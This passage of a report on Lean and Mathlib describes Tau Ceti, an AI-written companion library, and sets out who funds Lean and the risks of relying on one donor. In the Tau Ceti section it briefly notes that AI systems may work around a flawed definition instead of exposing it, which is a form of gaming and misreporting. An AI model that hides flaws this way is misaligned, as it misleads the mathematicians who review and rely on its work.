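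One way to protect Mathlib's reviewers is to send AI-written code elsewhere. Morrison and Commelin had proposed a separate library for it, and in July 2026 the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched one, called Tau Ceti. By mid-October it had more than 3 million lines, compared with 2.5 million for Mathlib by de Moura's count.

People write Tau Ceti's roadmaps, which set out the mathematics to formalize, and other people review them. AI systems write the code and review each pull request against human-written rules on matters such as correctness, generality and naming. The AI reviewers must check for definitions that do not match the intended mathematics and for theorems that are true only because they make no real claim. For example, a theorem about all numbers that are both even and odd is true only because no such numbers exist.

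Tau Ceti's organizers acknowledge that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They expect trust to grow as people and AI systems prove more theorems with them, since a wrong definition should eventually lead to results that conflict with known mathematics. This is a reasonable test for definitions that many later theorems use, but a weaker one for definitions that few theorems use. AI systems may also work around a flaw in a definition instead of exposing it.

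Tau Ceti uses Mathlib's definitions and follows its design decisions. Every hour, a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib and proposes an update, and AI systems repair whatever the update breaks. If this keeps working, it would remove much of the human labor of keeping up with changes to Mathlib.

The organizers will not submit Tau Ceti's code to Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may adapt parts of it, but those parts must go through the usual human review. Tau Ceti therefore does not lengthen Mathlib's review queue by itself, though it could if many people start adapting its code.

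AI labor also costs money. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. The organizers cover the first reviews for individuals and experiments, although they admit they have no real budget for this. They hope that large contributors will eventually pay for everyone's reviews, in money or computing. They also worry that the cost of AI will exclude some mathematicians.

So far there is little evidence that others use the library. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine Lean packages that depend on it, and at least three come from Morrison or from the organization that publishes Lean. One is Hex, a Lean FRO project in which people specify computer algebra programs and AI agents write the programs and prove them correct.

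The Lean FRO also runs Palomar, a public registry of results checked in Lean. Each entry shows the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. Results that use Tau Ceti must name a fixed version of it that has passed a security audit, so that readers can check the same code later.

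## Who else pays, and how far Lean depends on one source

Alex Gerko's $10 million supports both of the paid teams behind Lean and Mathlib. But other donors backed the Lean FRO before that gift, and many grants pay for work that uses Lean. The table lists the main backers. "Committed" means a donor has announced the money, though the recipient may not have received all of it. A total would be misleading because the amounts are in three currencies, cover different periods and in one case include computing power.

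| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | What it pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Simons Foundation International, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin | Lean FRO | Not stated | Development and maintenance | Still listed as supporters in January 2026 |
| 2023 | XTX Markets | AI Mathematical Olympiad | $10 million | Prizes | Committed; teams won $393,000 in 2024 and 2025 |
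| December 2024 to March 2026 | XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | Mostly research projects | Committed; $18 million awarded in 2025 |
| Not stated | XTX Markets | Project Numina | €3 million | Research | Awarded |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative | $10 million | Maintenance and new features | Committed |
| September 2025 | US National Science Foundation, Simons Foundation | Institute at Carnegie Mellon University | Not stated | Research and workshops | Three-year pilot |
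| October 2026 | Simons Foundation, OpenAI, Anthropic | Mathematicians who apply | $15 million in money and resources | Workshops, conferences and other activities | Committed |
| October 2026 | XTX Markets | Langlands Lab, Imperial College London | £5 million | Research and free tools | Committed |
| None | US government | Mathematics institutes | $112.5 million over five years | A formal library and AI systems | Proposal only |

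Of these backers, only Gerko and the Lean FRO's first donors pay directly for the upkeep of Lean or Mathlib. The others pay for research, prizes or events.

### The Lean FRO's other supporters

*The Lean Focused Research Organization*, a 2023 presentation by Sebastian Ullrich, named Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin as supporters, but not Gerko. In January 2026 de Moura listed the Simons Foundation, Sloan, Merkin and Gerko as existing supporters, but gave an amount only for Gerko's 2025 gift. Without the other amounts, Gerko's share of the Lean FRO's budget cannot be calculated.

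Gerko's $5 million gift to the Lean FRO funds a three-year project to improve the interface, with a team of one principal engineer and four senior engineers. If all the money goes to that team, it comes to about $330,000 per engineer per year. That is a plausible cost for senior software engineers, including taxes, benefits and equipment, so the gift probably leaves little for other work. Other sources presumably fund most repairs to the kernel.

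Some support comes as working time. De Moura is both the Lean FRO's chief architect and a senior principal applied scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), though it is unclear how much of his paid time at AWS goes to Lean. Outsiders also contribute code. The largest of the 2025 speed-ups that de Moura reported cut the computation needed to build Mathlib by 9.7%. Most of that reduction, 8.1%, came from one pull request by Jovan Gerbscheid, who was not on the Lean FRO's team.

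### Public money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for formal mathematics through the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University. It is one of six mathematics institutes the NSF supports, according to Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing*, and the Simons Foundation also funds it. CPS-VO's *New NSF-Funded Institute at Carnegie Mellon to Advance AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery* describes ICARM as a three-year pilot.

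ICARM's money can help Lean without going to either paid team. In October 2025, for example, ICARM and an older NSF-funded institute in Berkeley held a week-long workshop on formalizing partial differential equations in Lean (Roberts, 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). Such events train new contributors and may fill gaps in Mathlib, but they do not employ anyone to review the results.

IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a much larger public program, but there is no sign that the government has funded it. Under the proposal, the government would spend $112.5 million over five years on the "Infinity Project", a contest among mathematics institutes to formalize all of mathematics. Experts would first translate mathematical statements into a language such as Lean by hand. AI systems would learn from these translations, extend the library and eventually produce new mathematics. The budget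 would also include money to continue the work after the five years, which project grants usually don't provide.

IFP argues that companies are unlikely to do this work because mathematics has no direct commercial value and the project would need mathematicians' trust. The commercial argument became less convincing in 2026, when AI companies formalized textbooks and large parts of algebraic geometry. The argument about trust is more convincing, because mathematicians still want experts to check the definitions in a company's library.

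### XTX's other grants

XTX Markets supports mathematics in several ways besides the AI for Math Fund. The Langlands Lab, which Kevin Buzzard will lead, is the most closely tied to Lean. According to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), the lab will study the Langlands program, a search for connections between distant fields, particularly number theory and analysis. It aims to produce new results checked in Lean, papers explaining them to other mathematicians, and free interactive tools for working through proofs.

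Buzzard also leads one of the AI for Math Fund's 2025 projects, so XTX's money now reaches Buzzard's group by two routes. The lab could help Mathlib by supplying definitions from an advanced part of number theory. But Mathlib's reviewers would have to check them, and the announcement does not mention funding for this review.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad offers prizes for publicly shared AI models. XTX Markets created it in 2023 with $10 million, including $5 million for a model that performs at the level of a gold medalist in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Smaller prizes reward progress toward that goal. Numina, a French nonprofit, won the first of these, worth $131,000, in 2024 and published its models and data. NemoSkills, a team that included Nvidia researchers, won $262,000 in 2025. XTX has since launched a third round worth $2.2 million.

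XTX also gave Numina a research grant of €3 million, far more than its prize. The prize pays teams for results they have already achieved, while the grant funds a nonprofit's work in advance. Both encourage open AI models for mathematics, and neither is aimed at maintaining Lean.

### The Simons Foundation's effort with OpenAI and Anthropic

The Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort on October 15 to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had released a collection of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, then withdrew three of them the next day. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. In one paper, the AI model used +1 where the paper's own conventions required −1. With the correct sign, a count that needed to be zero was not zero,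 so a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two papers used the same construction.

Lean is good at catching errors of this kind because its kernel would reject a calculation with the wrong sign. It would not help mathematicians decide which of the other 719 papers are worth reading or understand the ideas in them. The new money is mainly for that sort of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the Simons Foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities for researchers to assess AI-assisted results, discuss how to use them and develop standards for reviewing them.

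OpenAI is giving $5 million, along with models and computing power. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is also giving $5 million, but that figure includes computing power and access to its Claude models. This would put the Simons Foundation's share at about $5 million. The total is therefore less than $15 million in cash and hard to compare with the AI for Math Fund's grants.

The AI for Math Fund mostly pays people to build software and datasets, while the Simons effort helps mathematicians cope with what AI systems have already produced. Some mathematicians resented having to do so. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics complained, according to Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem* (2026).

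It is unclear whether any of the $15 million will reach Lean or Mathlib. The only Lean funding EconoTimes mentions is the foundation's past support. A workshop on formalization would seem to fit the program, but a permanent team of reviewers would not fit easily. Applications for the foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) were due on December 1, so it had not had time to choose the recipients by early December.

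### Whether AI companies help with the upkeep

Companies used Lean for some of the best-known mathematical results of 2026. In February, mathematicians used Math, Inc.'s Gauss system to complete the formal verification of Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. Anthropic used Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither company had to pay for Lean, because it is open-source.

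Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, regards this kind of commercial use as a success. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, he said that software from focused research organizations had helped create an industry of AI for mathematics, and that some of its start-ups were now "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. Donors pay for focused research organizations so that others can build on the results. But if start-ups worth billions depend on Lean, it is reasonable to ask why charity should keep paying for its repairs.

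AI companies do contribute in other ways:

- **Staff:** Two of Mathlib's maintainers work for Google DeepMind and Harmonic, and de Moura works for AWS.
- **Code:** In May 2025 Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean. AWS and Google DeepMind also support CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, along with groups at two universities.
- **Testing:** Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel for bugs after the false Collatz disproof of July 2026.

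There is less evidence about money. Neither Ullrich's list of the Lean FRO's supporters nor de Moura's includes an AI company. But both lists predate the results above, and the Lean FRO also thanks unnamed organizations on its website, so AI companies may have given money since.

The companies' in-kind contributions are valuable, but they tend to follow the companies' own needs. A company that relies on Lean to check its AI systems has a strong reason to find bugs in the kernel, but less reason to pay someone to decide whether a volunteer's definition belongs in Mathlib, although its own systems may later depend on that definition. Apart from the two maintainers' time, the companies' known contributions do little to shorten Mathlib's review queue.

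### What the Harvard summit recommended

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed some of these problems at Harvard on October 22 and 23, 2026. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice, and that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained. It also calls for connected, curated repositories of mathematics and for lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, among universities, companies and government agencies.

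None of the summit's ten top recommendations covers who should pay to maintain the libraries. However, the participants suggested that mathematics departments give credit in hiring and promotion for formalization and for contributing to and maintaining open-source projects, which could bring in more labor.

Of Mathlib's 28 maintainers, 17 work at universities or public research institutes. Those employers already support Mathlib indirectly when their staff spend working hours on it, though no list of donors includes them. A young mathematician who spends a month reviewing pull requests may have less to show a hiring committee than one who writes a paper. If departments counted both, more people could review without hurting their job prospects. Donors cannot easily buy this kind of support, and it would not depend on any single donor.

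### What dependence on Gerko and XTX risks

Gerko's wealth comes from XTX Markets, so his personal gifts and the firm's grants both depend on one business. XTX supports the Langlands Lab, Numina, the Olympiad prizes and the AI for Math Fund, which UCLA describes as one of the largest philanthropic commitments to AI tools for mathematics. If XTX had several bad years, or if Gerko lost interest in mathematics, the paid teams and many of the researchers who use Lean could lose funding at the same time.

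A shortage of funds looks unlikely for now. XTX's profit rose by a third in 2025, to £1.7 billion, and the firm committed more than £150 million to charity that year, according to City AM's *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* (2026). Gerko's $10 million is well under 1% of that profit. But the same article attributes much of the firm's recent success to market volatility, which may not last. Priorities could also change at any time, however well the firm is doing.

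XTX may also have a financial interest in how AI companies use Lean. XTX's news page links to a Financial News article whose headline refers to the firm "striking gold with Anthropic". This suggests a profitable investment in Anthropic, but the headline doesn't give its size or date. Anthropic uses Lean, so one might worry that XTX would favor features that AI companies want over those that mathematicians need.

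There is little evidence that this has happened. The Lean FRO is building tools for AI agents, but it would have good reason to do so without pressure from a donor, because AI systems now write so much Lean code. Gerko's own gift to the team is for an interface that makes Lean easier for people to use.

Any donor would also have limited control over Lean and Mathlib. Lean's open-source license lets anyone copy the software and keep developing it, so a donor could not take it away. Mathlib's maintainers decide what enters the library, and 19 of the 28 work outside the teams that Gerko supports. A donor could not get a false theorem accepted for long, because anyone can recheck a proof with independently written kernels.

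These safeguards protect the software and the proofs, but they don't fund staff. The Mathlib Initiative looks more exposed than the Lean FRO because it started with Gerko's $5 million, whereas the Lean FRO was already two years old and had at least three other donors when the 2025 gift arrived. If the Initiative closed, Mathlib would still work and its maintainers would still be in charge, but volunteers would have to take over the staff's work, which would likely slow reviews and updates.

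The Simons Foundation is the most obvious alternative funder, since it already supports the Lean FRO, ICARM and the effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. If it replaced Gerko, Lean would still depend on a single large donor, though perhaps a steadier one, because a foundation's giving depends less on one person's interests.

Funding for Lean is likely to become a pressing question in 2028. The Lean FRO's five-year mission ends around the middle of that year, as does its three-year interface project, counting from Gerko's gift. ICARM's three-year pilot is due to end a few months later. Sam Rodriques, who developed the idea of focused research organizations with Marblestone, told FAS that these organizations should generally close or become something else after five years, although some projects need more time. Marblestone said that a few had already turned into new nonprofits. The Lean FRO's engineers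 could move to such a nonprofit, but it would need its own donors or paying users.
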